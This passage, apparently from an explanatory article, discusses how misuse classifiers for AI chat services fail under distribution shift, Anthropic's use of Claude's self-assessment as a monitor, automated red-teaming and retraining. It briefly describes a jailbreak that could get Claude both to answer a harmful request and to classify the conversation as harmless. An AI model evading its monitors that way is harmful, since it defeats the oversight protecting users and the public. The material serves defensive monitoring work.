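Both explanations fit the unlabelled data perfectly, since the filter detects only that 17% of messages contain a threat. An operator who assumed label shift would report an unchanged recall of 80%, when it might have fallen to 50%. To tell which explanation is right, the operator needs labels from the new service or some outside reason to believe one of them.

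Garg and colleagues nevertheless propose a method for estimating the error rate on new data that often works. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of validation examples scoring below it equals the classifier's error rate on those examples. The share of new examples scoring below that threshold is the estimated error rate on the new data. For example, suppose the classifier has a 5% error rate on validation messages and the least confident 5% of them score below 0.7. If 12% of a new batch scores below 0.7, the estimated error rate for that batch is 12%.

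Across several image and language datasets, including some from *WILDS*, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues stress that the method is bound to fail on some shifts. In triage, it overlooks confident misses, as referral does, because it counts them as correct decisions.

### Anthropic's self-assessment

A reviewer that checks every conversation, whatever score the small classifier gave it, doesn't have this blind spot. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude for this. After each of Claude's responses, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude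 refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

Asking Claude for the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output, because Claude has just processed the conversation and the system keeps the intermediate results in memory. A separate large model would have to process the whole conversation again.

A model's self-assessment doesn't depend on a small classifier's training set, so a gap in that set won't necessarily affect it. Self-assessment should also improve as the model does. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* makes a similar case for using general models as monitors, arguing that detecting misuse is itself a capability and that more powerful models could catch subtler problems.

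On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not recall. If the stronger classifier caught 80% of all harmful conversations, self-assessment would catch between 62% and 82% of them, depending on how many of the other 20% it flagged.

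The classifier used as the yardstick is probably a Claude model too, because Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's classifiers as prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude. The two may therefore miss some of the same conversations, and no one could tell this from the 78% figure. For example, a jailbreak that gets Claude to answer a harmful request might also get it to classify the conversation as harmless.

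Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. But the assessment comes after the response, so it can't stop the first harmful answer. Anthropic uses it as one layer among several.

### Retraining on failures

An operator that finds a failure can label similar messages and retrain the classifier, but finding the failure may take days. If a new kind of miss makes up one in 10,000 passed messages and reviewers read 1,000 at random each day, they will find the first example after ten days on average. By then, a service that passes four million messages a day would have let through about 4,000 of these misses. The operator still has to collect more examples, then retrain and test the classifier.

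Developers can find some failures faster by attacking their own classifiers. Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, on eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. This shortens the search for deliberate attacks, but the system can't be relied on to produce the slang that teenagers will use next year.

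Retraining may also fix only the most recent failure. When Kamath and colleagues added 2,000 questions from one of the five outside datasets to BERT's training data, accuracy on that dataset rose by about 14 points on average (calculated from the published figures), compared with an average of 2.5 points on the other four. Shire and Kim's hard negatives had a similarly narrow effect.

Careless retraining can teach the classifier a new spurious feature. If the operator adds 500 messages about self-harm that contain "barcode" and none about shopping, the classifier will probably learn to flag the word. The training data also needs harmless examples with the same word, and harmful examples that express the same distress in other words. Adding examples of related kinds of harm can help too, although in the MOOD experiments this did almost nothing to improve detection of insecure code.

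After each round of retraining, the developer needs test messages from a source that wasn't used in it. Messages that exposed the failure can't serve as the test once they are in the training data. Training on half of them and testing on the other half doesn't solve this, as the LODO tests showed. Synthetic tests also leave doubt about how a classifier will perform in use. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons flagged none of the harmless synthetic exchanges and almost 95% of the harmful ones, but real conversations may differ in ways that matter.

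A new test source also becomes less reliable as developers reuse it to choose between models. Suppose a developer tests 20 retrained versions on the same 200 harmful messages and keeps the best. If every version had a true recall of 90% and their errors were independent, the best one would still score about 94% by chance. The next random audit can supply new test messages from current traffic, but if only one in 10,000 audited messages is a harmful one the classifier missed, the audit will supply very few harmful messages. The developer will therefore usually need a new outside collection too.
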